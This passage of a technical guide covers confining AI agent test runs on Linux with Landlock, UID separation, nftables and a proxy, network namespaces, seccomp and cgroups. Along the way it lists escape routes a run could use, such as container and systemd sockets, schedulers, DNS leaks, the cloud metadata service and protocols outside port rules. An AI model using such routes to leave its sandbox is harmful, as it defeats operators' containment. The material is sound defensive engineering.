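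Different programs can also add layers. Salaün gives the example of an image viewer. The user's login session has a broad first layer, the tool that starts the viewer adds a narrower one, and the viewer then restricts itself to its cache and the picture it displays. The kernel opens the picture only if all three layers allow it. A malicious picture that takes over the viewer may be able to leave something in the cache that prevents the viewer from restricting itself next time, but the two outer layers will still apply.

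According to Salaün, the checks add little overhead. The kernel merges all layers into one structure and does most checks when a process opens a file, rather than at each read or write.

### Moving files between directories

Because Landlock decides by location, moving a file can change what a process may do with it. Suppose the supervisor creates `/srv/runs/17/tools` and adds a rule that allows execution there, so that the agent can install command-line programs. The workspace rule already allows reading and writing in the same directory. A command then tries to move a program it has just built:

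```python
os.rename("/srv/runs/17/project/build/tool",
          "/srv/runs/17/tools/tool")
```

Landlock blocks any move or hard link that would give a file more permissions than it had before. For example, if a run can read and write files in one directory and can also execute them in another, moving or hard-linking a file from the first to the second fails with EXDEV.

To move a file to a different directory, a process also needs the `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REFER` permission on both directories, or the call fails with EXDEV. It must be allowed to create that type of file in the destination and to remove it from the source, or the call fails with EACCES. Renaming a file within one directory doesn't need the REFER permission.

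Linux has long returned EXDEV when a program tries to rename a file across two mounted filesystems, so many programs handle it. The `mv` command and Python's `shutil.move` copy the file and delete the original, but `os.rename` raises an exception.

In this example the copy succeeds, and the run can then execute the new file in `tools`. That doesn't defeat the restriction, because the run was already allowed to create executable files there. The rule on moves matters for files that the process can't read, or can't change, in their original directory. Without it, the process could gain that access by moving the files to a directory that allows it, whereas copying a file requires permission to read the source.

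REFER is also the only file action that every ruleset denies even when it isn't on the ruleset's list of handled actions. The second layer for the test command therefore blocks moves between directories unless the launcher adds REFER to that layer's list and allows it where needed.

### Which processes the rules cover

Every process that run 17 starts after enforcement inherits its Landlock domain, and the domain survives exec. Children started before enforcement are unaffected. A process can add more layers, but no process can remove one. When the last process in a domain exits, the kernel discards the rules. Landlock leaves nothing on disk, so the supervisor has no Landlock state to clean up before it reuses UID 30017.

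The launcher must enforce the ruleset in the child because the runtime could never remove it from itself. If the runtime restricted itself with run 17's rules, it would lose access to its own keys, its logs and every other workspace. If it later added run 18's rules, it would be left with only `/usr`, because the first layer would block `/srv/runs/18` and the second would block `/srv/runs/17`.

A process can have at most 16 Landlock layers, and trying to add another fails with E2BIG. A supervisor that restricted itself for each tool call would therefore run out. If it instead starts a child for each call, the child begins with only the supervisor's layers, usually none, and adds one or two. A run can make thousands of tool calls this way without approaching the limit, so programs inside it can still restrict themselves.

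Before Linux 7.0, `landlock_restrict_self` could restrict only the thread that called it. Threads in a process share memory, so code in the restricted thread could change memory that the others use and make them open files on its behalf. Linux 7.0 added a flag that restricts all of a process's threads at once, similar to one that seccomp already had, as Salaün notes in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* (2026). The launcher doesn't need the flag because a child has only one thread after fork. If a runtime's language can't safely run code between fork and exec, the runtime can start a small single-threaded helper that applies the restrictions and then executes the command.

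Landlock also restricts tracing. A process in a domain can trace only processes in the same domain or in one nested inside it, and the kernel applies the same check to sensitive files in `/proc`. Even if run 17 shared the runtime's UID, it couldn't read the runtime's environment from `/proc`. If each tool call enforces the ruleset separately, a debugger started in one call can't attach to a server left running by an earlier call. To allow this, an operator can start all of a run's commands from one restricted parent process.

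### What each kernel version supports

A program can ask the kernel for its Landlock ABI version, which indicates which restrictions are available. This is more reliable than checking the kernel version, because distributors sometimes add newer features to older kernels. ManKier's *landlock*, a copy of the Linux manual page, lists the mainline releases for the first six ABI versions, but only as a guide. Salaün's merge requests, *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) and *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026), give the releases for two recent ABI versions.

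| ABI | Linux release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | The 13 original file actions |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between directories (always denied before) |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Binding and connecting TCP sockets, by port |
| 5 | 6.10 | Device-specific commands (`ioctl`) on device files |
| 6 | 6.12 | Limits on signals and on abstract UNIX sockets |
| 7 | 6.15 | Control over the logging of denied requests |
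| 8 | 7.0 | Enforcement on all threads of a process |
| 9 | 7.1 | Connecting to UNIX sockets that have a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP sockets, and a way to silence selected log entries |

Linux 7.3 raises the Landlock ABI version to 11. It adds a flag that makes `landlock_restrict_self` set no_new_privs, but only after every step that could fail has succeeded, according to Suess, in *[PATCH v3 1/4] landlock*. The flag makes little difference to the launcher in this example, which exits if either setting no_new_privs or applying the Landlock rules fails. Linux 7.3 also changes how file rules treat whiteouts, the special objects that mark deleted files in OverlayFS, a filesystem that combines several directory trees into one. Creating a whiteout requires permission to create regular files, according to Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026).

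Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), the October 2026 edition of the kernel documentation, also describes ABI 12, which can limit the capabilities a process uses and the kinds of namespace it creates or enters. A namespace gives processes their own view of, for example, mounts or users. Kernel developers are supposed to raise the ABI number only once per release, so ABI 12 should arrive in a kernel after 7.3.

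### What Landlock doesn't restrict

Inherited file descriptors keep working under Landlock, as they do after a change of user, so the launcher still has to close them. A process outside the sandbox can also open a file and pass the descriptor in through a UNIX socket.

Permission to truncate also stays with the descriptor. If run 17 opens a file without this permission and passes the descriptor to an unrestricted process, that process can't truncate the file through it either.

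**Metadata.** Salaün lists several families of system calls that Landlock can't yet restrict, including `stat`, `access`, `chdir`, `chmod`, `chown`, `setxattr`, `utime` and `flock`. Run 17 can use `stat` to learn whether a file exists, how large it is and when it last changed, as long as the run has search permission on the parent directories. File names and sizes in an open home directory may reveal a lot.

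A separate UID matters most for the other calls. Only a file's owner or a privileged process can change its mode, so run 17 can't change the modes of run 18's files. If both runs had the same UID and could reach each other's workspaces, run 17 could use `chmod` to lock run 18 out of its own project, even though Landlock would stop run 17 from reading the code.

**Special filesystems.** Landlock rules can't name pipes, sockets or namespaces, which are outside the ordinary directory tree. Pipes and sockets appear under `/proc/<pid>/fd`, and namespaces under `/proc/<pid>/ns`. The restriction on tracing stops a run from reaching those that belong to processes outside its domain, but it still makes sense to leave `/proc` off the list of allowed directories until a program needs it.

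An operator might use OverlayFS to give each run a writable copy of a large project without duplicating every file. Landlock treats the combined tree and the directories it is built from as separate, so a rule on one has no effect on the others. The launcher should attach its rule to the combined tree after mounting it. If it picks the wrong directory, the run usually can't open its own project, so the mistake is easy to notice.

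A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second path, and the more likely mistake with one is allowing too much access. If the supervisor bind-mounts the shared package directory inside `/srv/runs/17`, the kernel reaches the workspace rule as it walks up the directory tree from any package, and that rule allows writing. File permissions or a read-only mount must then protect the packages.

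Processes with Landlock file restrictions can't change mounts, since that could let them bypass the rules. Tools such as bubblewrap therefore have to set up their mounts before the launcher enforces Landlock, and they won't work as usual inside the run.

Before ABI 3, Landlock couldn't stop a process from truncating a file that ordinary file permissions let it change, even in a directory where the ruleset allowed only reading. Since ABI 3, writing and truncating have been separate permissions, but they overlap in confusing ways. `creat` needs the truncate permission if the file already exists. A process can truncate a file while opening it for reading, without Landlock's write permission. On some filesystems, a process that has a file open for writing can use `fallocate` to remove part of the file without the truncate permission. The June 2026 edition of Salaün's *Landlock* therefore advises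 granting both permissions or neither.

Landlock is kernel code and has had flaws. One sometimes let a process gain permissions by moving or linking files after a directory had left the part of the tree covered by a bind mount. A fix exists, and a program can check which documented flaws the running kernel has fixed. Salaün warns that most programs shouldn't do this check, because a careless one may disable the sandbox altogether. For operators, the practical answer is to install kernel updates. Tests cover about 92% of Landlock's code, according to the 7.3 merge request, but line coverage can't show that they tried every combination of mounts and moves.

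Landlock doesn't distinguish files that configure the next sandbox from other files, so the supervisor should keep its lists of allowed paths outside every workspace. *ai-jail*, a sandboxing tool for coding agents, stores its settings in the project directory so that teams can share them (AkitaOnRails, 2026). Agents normally have write access there, so a person should review any change to the settings file before the next start.

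### What to do on an older kernel

The kernel may support only some of the Landlock restrictions a launcher is meant to apply, or none. The query for the ABI version fails with ENOSYS if the kernel was built without Landlock, and with EOPNOTSUPP if Landlock was disabled at boot. In the second case, the administrator can enable it by adding `landlock` to the kernel's `lsm=` boot parameter.

The kernel documentation strongly encourages a best-effort approach, in which a program reads the Landlock ABI version, drops the actions that version doesn't support and restricts the rest. If Landlock isn't available at all, the sample code prints a message and continues without it. The manual page's example does the same, and a comment in the code describes this as a graceful fallback.

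This is sound advice for the developers it addresses. Someone who publishes an image viewer can't choose users' kernels, and a viewer that refused to open pictures on an older system would protect nobody. For a program that is probably harmless, partial restrictions are better than none. Salaün says an application shouldn't sandbox itself if doing so might break something users legitimately need. He also admits a best-effort approach can be complicated to implement correctly. For instance, a program that has to move files between directories can't use ABI 1 at all.

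*ai-jail* follows this approach for agents. It uses Landlock ABI 3 where available, falls back to ABI 1, and silently runs without Landlock if the kernel lacks it. The user still has a sandbox in that case, because Bubblewrap provides the main isolation and Landlock is an additional layer. Even so, the silence is hard to defend, because the user can't tell that a layer is missing.

The case for failing closed, which means refusing to start a run when a required restriction isn't available, is stronger for unattended runs because the operator can replace the kernel, the command is untrusted from the start, and no one is watching to act on a warning. If a change to the boot settings disables Landlock, every test suite will still pass, so the operator may not find out until a run has read something it shouldn't have.

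The XZ Utils backdoor shows how a missing sandbox can go unnoticed. A maintainer who had spent more than two years gaining trust in this widely used compression project added the backdoor in 2024. One of the malicious changes deliberately broke the configuration check for Landlock support. A build that treats a failed check as a sign of an older system leaves the sandbox out, and the program works as before.

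Failing closed can take a whole fleet out of service after one bad update, even though separate UIDs would still have protected most files. The supervisor can limit the disruption by checking the ABI version when it starts, before it accepts work. A host that fails the check receives no runs, and the operator gets one clear error instead of hundreds of failed tasks.

Exiting also takes less code than best effort. If a launcher requests an action that the kernel doesn't support, `landlock_create_ruleset` fails with EINVAL, and the launcher shown above exits. Best effort needs extra logic to remove the action from the ruleset and from every rule that includes it, and to skip any rule left with no actions.

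An operator can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum version and using newer restrictions where they exist. For file rules alone, ABI 3 is a sensible minimum, because a run on an older kernel could empty files that it's only supposed to read. A runtime that relies on Landlock to restrict signals or local sockets needs a higher minimum. Best effort with a visible warning is reasonable on a developer's laptop when someone is watching the agent. The host in the example runs other people's jobs unattended, so it should refuse to start run 17 if any required restriction is missing.

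## Limiting the network, local services and system calls

File rules and a separate UID control which files run 17 can read, but not where it can send their contents. The project may be confidential, and a test can upload all of it to a web server in a few lines of Python. Landlock's file rules don't stop this because a network socket, the endpoint of a connection, has no path, and the UID doesn't restrict network access either.

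A run can also act outside its sandbox through a service on the same machine. If run 17 can use a container engine to start a program, that program runs under the engine's user and outside the run's Landlock domain and cgroup. Limiting a run's connections therefore includes limiting which local services it can connect to.

### Landlock's port rules

Landlock can restrict TCP since ABI 4 and UDP since ABI 10. For each protocol, it has one action for binding a socket to a local port and another for contacting a remote port. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine, such as 443 for HTTPS. As with files, the ruleset lists the actions it handles, and each rule allows some of those actions on one port.

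Suppose runs may use the network only through a proxy on port 3128. The launcher adds the four network actions to its ruleset and allows one port:

```c
/* Binding and connecting, for both TCP and UDP: */
attr.handled_access_net = NET_ACTIONS;

/* After landlock_create_ruleset: */
struct landlock_net_port_attr proxy = {
    .allowed_access = LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_TCP,
    .port = 3128,
};
if (landlock_add_rule(ruleset, LANDLOCK_RULE_NET_PORT,
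                      &proxy, 0) != 0) _exit(126);
```

Landlock's port rules can't specify an address. An operator who allows port 443 for package downloads also lets the run connect to every other HTTPS server on the internet, including one set up to collect stolen data. Port rules work well for blocking TCP and UDP completely, but anything more selective also requires a firewall.

Landlock's port rules also interfere with tests that start their own server. Such a test usually binds to port 0 so that the kernel picks a free port. Landlock has a rule that allows this but no equivalent for connecting, so the test can start its server but can't reach it. The project would have to use fixed ports.

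UDP has no connection to check, so Landlock checks permission when a program sets a socket's remote port or sends a packet to an explicit destination. If the socket has no local port yet, the kernel assigns one automatically, and Buffet (2026), in *[PATCH v5 2/6] landlock*, made that assignment require permission to bind to port 0. DNS lookups, which translate host names into addresses, will all fail if a launcher allows UDP port 53 but not port 0.

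Landlock's TCP rules don't cover Multipath TCP (MPTCP), which can spread one connection over several network paths and uses the same port numbers as TCP. The rules originally restricted MPTCP and other protocols they weren't meant for, until a correction limited them to plain TCP. Ordinary TCP clients can connect to an MPTCP server, and Go's standard library has used MPTCP for listening by default since version 1.24, according to Noack (2026), in *[PATCH 0/6] landlock*. Noack proposed separate MPTCP permissions in August 2026, but the October edition of Salaün's documentation doesn't list them, so another layer has to block MPTCP for now.

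Landlock's connect rule also had a flaw involving TCP Fast Open, which lets a client send data with its connection request. Operators only need to install a kernel that includes the fix from Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4*.

### Firewall rules and a filtering proxy

The Linux packet filter, nftables, can match a packet's destination address and the UID of the process that sent it. An operator can use it to block all traffic from the run UIDs except connections to a local proxy. The proxy makes web requests on the runs' behalf and refuses requests to any host that isn't on its allowlist.

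In *The Three-UID Containment Pattern for AI Agents on Linux*, Waldrep gives three accounts on a developer's workstation different network access. The operator's account has normal internet access for the browser and other programs the operator uses. The proxy's account also has internet access, because the agent's outbound traffic goes through the proxy. The agent's account can reach only the loopback interface, which carries traffic between programs on the same machine.

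Waldrep argues that two accounts, one for the operator and one for the proxy, leave nowhere safe to run the agent. If the agent runs as the proxy's user, the firewall can't distinguish its packets from the proxy's and has to let them out. If it runs as the operator's user, it can access everything the operator can.

This shows that the agent needs its own UID, but not that three UIDs are necessary. The operator could run the proxy under their own account, and the firewall would still block the agent. A third account is useful because the proxy processes untrusted data all day, and a flaw in it shouldn't expose the operator's SSH keys. On the example host, the runtime takes the operator's role because it needs to reach the model's provider, and the reserved run UIDs take the agent's role.

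The rules for that host are short:

```
table inet agent_runs {
    chain output {
        type filter hook output priority filter; policy accept;

        meta skuid 30000-30999 ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 3128 accept
        meta skuid 30000-30999 reject
    }
}
```

The `inet` table covers both IPv4 and IPv6. The last rule doesn't specify a protocol, so it applies to UDP and to MPTCP, whose packets the firewall treats as TCP. `reject` makes a blocked connection fail at once. With `drop`, programs would wait until they timed out, and run 17 has only ten minutes.

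Waldrep's own rules are looser because they accept all loopback traffic, which exposes every service listening on the machine. Developers often run databases and debugging tools there without a password. The rules also let the agent send DNS queries to the local resolver. The resolver forwards queries to outside servers, so a run could leak data by putting it into the host names it looks up. Programs that use an HTTP proxy leave the lookup to the proxy, so runs don't need DNS.

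The PyPI tool that runs agents as a separate user suggests redirecting ports 80 and 443 to a local proxy. This catches programs that ignore proxy settings, but the published commands aren't ready to copy. They allow UDP port 53 to any address and don't cover IPv6, and their final rule also drops the redirected traffic because no rule allows the proxy's port. With the rules above, the launcher instead adds `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` to the clean environment, and programs that ignore these variables can't connect.

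A proxy can normally read the host name of an HTTPS request but not the contents. To inspect the contents, it has to decrypt the traffic, which works only if the run's programs trust the proxy's certificate authority. Waldrep sets four environment variables for this because Node.js, OpenSSL, Python's requests library and curl each look for certificates differently. He warns that missing certificates are easy to mistake for a firewall problem.

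A list of allowed hosts doesn't stop a run from uploading data to one of them, and many package and code-hosting sites accept uploads. The proxy connects under its own UID, so it must refuse requests for the host's addresses and the internal network. Otherwise run 17 could use it to reach services that the firewall blocks. On a cloud machine, these include the metadata service, which may give credentials to any process on that machine that requests them.

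If the firewall table isn't loaded, all runs have full network access and nothing fails visibly. The supervisor should check for the table before it accepts work, just as it checks the Landlock version.

### An empty network namespace

A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routes and firewall rules. A new one contains only a loopback interface, initially switched off, so there is no route to anywhere. The supervisor can prepare one for run 17 with two commands:

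```sh
ip netns add run17
ip -n run17 link set lo up
```

The launcher joins the namespace with the `setns` system call before it gives up its privileges. Every tool call in the run should join the same namespace, because otherwise a server started in one call would be unreachable from the next.

This suits test suites because run 17's tests can start servers on any port and connect to them, and run 18's can use the same port numbers without a conflict. Neither run can reach a database on the host's loopback interface. The firewall rules above, by contrast, block a run's connections to its own test servers, since those packets also come from a run UID.

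Salaün cautions that namespaces weren't designed for access control. They offer no fine-grained restrictions, and their complexity can lead to security problems, especially if untrusted processes can manipulate them. A run that needs no network doesn't need fine-grained restrictions, but the complexity is a good reason to have trusted code create the namespace and to prevent the run from creating more namespaces.

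A run that must download packages needs network access outside its namespace. The operator can connect the namespace to the host with a virtual network link, but the host then treats the run's traffic as forwarded rather than sent by a local user, so the UID rules no longer apply. The firewall has to match traffic by the link it arrives on instead.

| | Landlock port rules | Firewall by UID, with a proxy | Empty network namespace |
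|---|---|---|---|
| Can allow one outside host and block the rest | No | Yes | No, unless the operator adds a link and a firewall |
| Tests can use their own local servers | Only on fixed ports | Only with extra rules | Yes |
| Blocks services on the host's loopback interface | Except on allowed ports | Except the proxy | Yes |
| Needs privileges to set up | No | Yes | Yes, in this launcher |
| Blocks UNIX sockets that have a path | No | No | No |

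For run 17, the best choice is to install the project's dependencies in advance and use an empty network namespace without Landlock port rules, so that local test servers work. Runs that need downloads can use the proxy, with the port rules as a second layer.

An inherited socket weakens all of these measures. A socket stays in the namespace where a process created it, nftables matches it by its creator's UID, and Landlock doesn't recheck an established TCP connection. The launcher therefore has to close the runtime's sockets along with its other descriptors.

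### Services on the same machine

Many services accept requests through a UNIX socket, which connects programs on the same machine. Most of these sockets have a path, such as `/run/docker.sock`, and a process that can reach the path can connect from any network namespace.

The `docker` command, for instance, sends a request to the Docker daemon, which starts the container. The daemon usually runs as root and can give a container access to any directory on the host. The container's processes don't descend from the launcher, so they inherit none of its restrictions. They also belong to a different cgroup, so run 17's memory limit doesn't apply to them and they survive when the supervisor kills the run.

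File permissions are the first defence. To connect to a socket, a process needs write permission on the socket file and search permission on the directories above it. Docker's socket is normally open only to root and the `docker` group, so UID 30017 can't use it. Other sockets are open to all users, including the system bus of D-Bus, a message service that programs use to call one another. Each service on that bus has to decide what a given caller may do.

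Until ABI 9, Landlock's file rules had no effect on these connections. Run 17 has no rule for `/run`, but it could have connected to any socket there that file permissions allowed. Noack (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/11] landlock*, calls this a surprising gap and notes that it allows an escape through any service that executes commands on request. His patches add `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_RESOLVE_UNIX`, which arrived in Linux 7.1. If a ruleset handles this action, connecting to a socket created outside the domain fails with EACCES unless a rule allows its path. Connections to sockets created inside the domain still work.

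Some UNIX sockets have an abstract name instead of a path, so file permissions can't protect them. A separate network namespace hides them, and since ABI 6 Landlock can limit a process to abstract sockets created in its own domain or one nested inside it. The launcher turns this on by setting `LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET` in the ruleset's `scoped` field, and no rule can add an exception.

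Like the restriction on tracing, these limits apply between tool calls if each call enforces the ruleset separately, so tests may be unable to reach a database started in an earlier call. If the database's socket has a path, the launcher can allow the new action on the workspace. If the socket is abstract, the calls need to run under the single restricted parent process.

An operator can list the listening UNIX sockets with `ss -xl` and check which ones a run user can reach. These matter most:

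| Service to deny | What a run could do with it |
|---|---|
| Docker, Podman and containerd | Start containers outside the sandbox, often with root's access to files |
| systemd, directly or through D-Bus | Start a program in another cgroup, without the run's Landlock rules |
| `cron`, `at` and cluster schedulers such as Slurm | Start a program after the run has ended, possibly on another machine |
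| SSH and GPG agents | Log in or sign with a key that the run can't read |
| The runtime's own control socket | Request tool calls for another run, or with fewer restrictions |
| Desktop services and terminal multiplexers such as tmux | Type commands into a person's session |

systemd needs particular care because it can also run a separate manager for each user. That manager accepts requests from processes with the same UID, so a separate UID doesn't help. If one were running for UID 30017, `systemd-run --user` could start a program with the right user but none of the run's Landlock rules. systemd normally starts these managers when somebody logs in. The launcher avoids the problem by changing the UID directly instead of opening a login session, and the operator should leave lingering, which keeps a user's manager running without a login, switched off for run users.

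Cluster schedulers often accept jobs over TCP, so blocking UNIX sockets isn't enough to stop a run from submitting jobs. Network restrictions help, but the scheduler should also refuse jobs from run UIDs.

### What a seccomp filter adds

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before each system call. It receives the call's number, the processor architecture and the raw argument values. It can let the call proceed, make it fail with a chosen error or kill the process. An unprivileged process must set no_new_privs before installing a filter. Child processes inherit the filter, and no process can remove it.

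Filtering system calls mainly helps by letting a run reach less of the shared kernel. A test suite uses only some of the several hundred calls Linux offers, so a filter can block the rest.

Any process can normally create a user namespace without special privileges, and it then holds every capability inside that namespace. no_new_privs doesn't prevent this, as Salaün notes. These capabilities let the process reach kernel code that is usually open only to root and may contain flaws, though they don't let it read root's files on the host. Landlock ABI 12 can restrict namespaces directly. On earlier kernels, a seccomp filter can refuse the calls that create them.

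Seccomp can't decide which files a run may open. A program that opens a file passes the kernel the memory address where the path is stored, and the filter can't read that memory. Reading it wouldn't be safe anyway, because another thread could change the path after the check but before the kernel used it. Landlock's socket rule had the same design problem. Noack rejected looking up the socket's path a second time because the path could have changed since the first lookup, and the kernel now checks the path it has already found.

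The `connect` call also passes its destination as a memory address, so a filter can't allow one host or port and refuse another. But `socket` takes the address family and protocol as plain numbers, so a filter can refuse MPTCP. Go programs then fall back to ordinary TCP, which the port rules do cover. A filter can also refuse VSOCK, which connects a virtual machine to its host without using IP and so bypasses an IP firewall. A proposed Landlock extension, *[RFC PATCH v4 01/19] landlock*, would restrict sockets by family, type and protocol too, but it isn't in the October 2026 documentation.

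A filter for run 17 could refuse the following:

| System calls | Reason to refuse them | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| `unshare`, `setns`, and `clone` with namespace flags | They create or enter namespaces | Bubblewrap, rootless containers and browser sandboxes |
| `socket`, except for UNIX, TCP and UDP sockets | Other protocols fall outside the port rules | Tools that list network interfaces |
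| `io_uring_setup` | It lets a program open files and sockets without the system calls that the filter checks | Some databases, unless they have a fallback |
| `bpf`, `perf_event_open` and `userfaultfd` | They expose complex kernel code that tests rarely need | Profilers and some virtual machines |
| `add_key`, `request_key` and `keyctl` | They give access to keys stored in the kernel | Some Kerberos setups |

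This is a list of refused calls, so any call that a future kernel adds will be available by default. A list of allowed calls would be stricter and suits a program whose behaviour is known, but an agent's projects may use almost any language or tool, and a standard library can start using a call after an update that nobody thought to allow. For a general test runner, refusing known risks is more practical, provided somebody reviews the list when the kernel changes.

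`clone3`, a newer form of `clone`, takes its flags from memory that the filter can't read, so the filter can't distinguish a request for a new thread from one for a new namespace. The filter should make `clone3` fail with ENOSYS, the error for a system call the kernel doesn't have. The standard C library, glibc, then falls back to `clone`, whose flags the filter can read. If the filter returns EPERM ("Operation not permitted") instead, glibc doesn't fall back and the program can't create threads.

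The filter must also check the architecture before the call's number, because a 64-bit x86 kernel can usually also run 32-bit programs, which use different numbers for the same calls. The simplest choice is to refuse all 32-bit calls unless a project needs them.

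## Limiting CPU, memory, processes and disk

A command can stay within every restriction described so far and still bring down the host by using too much memory or starting too many processes. A seccomp filter can't just block the system calls involved, because test suites need to allocate memory and start processes. Cgroups let the kernel track the total resource use of a group of processes and enforce limits on it.

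### How the kernel groups processes

Version 2 of cgroups arranges all processes on a machine in a single tree of directories, usually at `/sys/fs/cgroup`. Each directory is a cgroup, and every process belongs to exactly one. The supervisor creates a cgroup with `mkdir` and sets its limits by writing to files inside it.

In the kernel's own guide, Heo's *Control Group v2* (2015), a controller is the part of the kernel that manages one resource, such as memory. Controllers are off by default, and writing to a cgroup's `cgroup.subtree_control` file turns them on for its children. A limit set on a cgroup also applies to everything below it in the tree, so a cgroup further down can have a tighter limit but can't exceed the one above.

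The example host could use this tree:

```
/sys/fs/cgroup
├── runtime      the supervisor and the model loop
└── agents       a combined ceiling for all runs
    ├── run17
    └── run18
```

These commands set up run 17:

```sh
cd /sys/fs/cgroup
echo "+cpu +memory +pids +io" > cgroup.subtree_control
mkdir agents
echo "+cpu +memory +pids +io" > agents/cgroup.subtree_control
mkdir agents/run17
echo "200000 100000" > agents/run17/cpu.max
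echo 4G  > agents/run17/memory.max
echo 0   > agents/run17/memory.swap.max
echo 1   > agents/run17/memory.oom.group
echo 256 > agents/run17/pids.max
```

A non-root cgroup can divide memory among its children only if it contains no processes of its own. The supervisor therefore puts no processes directly in `agents`.

On most distributions systemd manages the top of the cgroup tree, so the supervisor should request a subtree with `Delegate=yes` in its service file instead of creating directories next to systemd's. If each run is a systemd service, the settings `CPUQuota=200%`, `MemoryMax=4G`, `MemorySwapMax=0`, `OOMPolicy=kill` and `TasksMax=256` have the same effect as the last five commands.

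### Placing the command before it starts

A new process starts in its parent's cgroup. The supervisor can move a process by writing its ID to another cgroup's `cgroup.procs` file, but any children it already has stay in the old cgroup. If the supervisor starts `python -m pytest` and moves it a moment later, any worker that pytest started in between stays in the runtime's cgroup, where run 17's limits don't apply.

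The kernel also keeps each piece of memory charged to the cgroup that first used it until that memory is freed, even if the process moves to another cgroup.

The launcher avoids both problems by moving itself into the cgroup. After the fork, while it still has root privileges, it writes `0` (meaning the writing process) to `agents/run17/cgroup.procs`. It then switches to UID 30017 and executes the command. If the write fails, the launcher exits. A runtime written in C can instead pass the `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP` flag to `clone3`, which creates the child directly in the cgroup.

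Run 17 can't move itself out of its cgroup. To do that, an unprivileged process needs write access to the `cgroup.procs` files of both the destination cgroup and the closest common ancestor of the source and destination. Root owns all of these files, so UID 30017 can't write to them.

A run needs a delegated cgroup only if its project manages cgroups itself, for example because its tests start containers. The operator can delegate `run17` by giving the run's UID write access to the directory and to its `cgroup.procs`, `cgroup.threads` and `cgroup.subtree_control` files. The run can then create cgroups below its own and divide its resources among them. It still can't move a process into `run18`, because that would require write access to `agents/cgroup.procs`. Root must keep ownership of the files that hold run 17's limits. The operator should also set `cgroup.max.descendants`, because the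 number of cgroups a run can create is otherwise unlimited.

### What happens at each limit

| Control | Value for run 17 | Effect at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | 200 ms per 100 ms | Slows the run |
| `memory.high` | No limit | Would slow the run |
| `memory.max` | 4 GiB | Kills, if the kernel can't free enough memory |
| `memory.swap.max` | 0 | Refuses to move the run's memory to disk |
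| `memory.oom.group` | 1 | Not a limit: extends a memory kill to the whole run |
| `pids.max` | 256 | Refuses new processes and threads |

**CPU.** The two numbers in `cpu.max` are a quota and a period, both in microseconds. Run 17 may use 200 ms of CPU time in every 100 ms, or two CPUs' worth. The kernel hands out the quota to the CPUs in slices, and once the quota is used up, the run's threads wait for the next period, according to *CFS Bandwidth Control* in the Linux kernel documentation.

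Two busy threads never reach this limit. Four busy threads use 4 ms of CPU time every millisecond, so they use up the quota in 50 ms and then wait for 50 ms. Many build tools and test runners start one worker for each CPU they detect, and on this host they may detect 16. Sixteen busy workers would run for 12.5 ms and wait for 87.5 ms. They would get the same total CPU time as two workers but use more memory, and tests with short internal deadlines could fail during the pauses. The launcher should therefore configure these tools to use two workers.

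`cpu.max` doesn't limit elapsed time. UT Austin's *Sandbox mechanics* lecture slides describe a job that runs for ten seconds but uses only five seconds of CPU time. A test that sleeps forever uses almost no CPU time, so run 17 still needs its ten-minute timeout. The timeout can't replace the other limits, because a program can exhaust the host's memory in seconds.

**Memory.** The cgroup's memory total includes memory used by the run's programs, cached copies of the files they read, some kernel data structures and network buffers. Reading a 20 GiB dataset won't get the run killed, because the kernel can drop cached file data and read it again later.

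When usage passes `memory.high`, the kernel slows the run's processes and tries hard to reclaim memory from them, but it never kills them for passing this limit. In extreme cases, the run may still exceed it. Heo recommends `memory.high` as the main memory control when another program watches the group and decides whether to give it more memory or end it. Without such a program, a test that leaks memory could run slowly until its timeout. It is better for Run 17 to fail quickly, so the example leaves `memory.high` unset.

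`memory.max` is the hard limit on a cgroup's memory use. If usage reaches it and the kernel can't reclaim enough, the out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process in the cgroup and leaves processes outside it alone.

Swap is disk space where the kernel can move memory that programs aren't currently using. By default, a cgroup's swap use has no limit, so on a host with swap, a test that leaks memory could fill its 4 GiB of memory and then the swap space, slowing the disk for everyone. Setting `memory.swap.max` to 0 prevents this.

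The OOM killer normally kills one process at a time. If it kills one of pytest's workers, the main process may hang or report a confusing failure. With `memory.oom.group` set to 1, the kernel kills every process in the cgroup, and the supervisor gets a clear result. Any database that an earlier tool call left running in the cgroup is also killed, so the next call may have to restart it.

Processes with an `oom_score_adj` of -1000 are exempt from the OOM killer, even in a group kill. Operators often give important services this setting, and child processes inherit it. If the supervisor has it, every command it starts would be exempt too, and the kernel couldn't enforce `memory.max` by killing the run's processes. The launcher should write 0 to `/proc/self/oom_score_adj` while it's still privileged. If it does this after changing user, the run could set the value back to -1000.

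Files in a memory-backed filesystem such as `/dev/shm` also count as memory. Killing the processes that wrote them doesn't free that memory, so run 17 could start its next tool call with much of its 4 GiB already in use. The supervisor has to delete these files after an OOM kill.

**Processes.** The limit of 256 includes threads, so 16 test workers that each load a numerical library with 16 threads would leave no room for pytest itself. Heo explains that processes need a separate limit because a program that keeps forking is likely to use up the available process IDs before it reaches a memory limit.

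### How many runs fit on the host

Limits cap usage without reserving resources, and the kernel allows them to add up to more than the machine has. The operator has to decide how much their total can exceed the machine's capacity.

Twelve runs like run 17 can use at most 48 of the host's 64 GiB of memory. The other 16 GiB are for the kernel, the runtime and cached files, with some slack because a cgroup can briefly exceed `memory.max` and the kernel doesn't track every kind of memory perfectly. The same twelve runs are allowed up to 24 CPUs in total, although the host has only 16.

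Overcommitting CPU by that much is tolerable because the kernel can give every run a smaller share. If all twelve runs are busy at once, each gets one and a third CPUs and works at two-thirds of its normal speed. A test suite that normally keeps two CPUs busy for eight minutes would then need twelve, and would hit its ten-minute timeout. If this happens often, the operator should admit fewer runs or allow more time. The supervisor stays responsive because sibling cgroups have equal weights by default, so `runtime` can get as much CPU time as all the runs in `agents` together.

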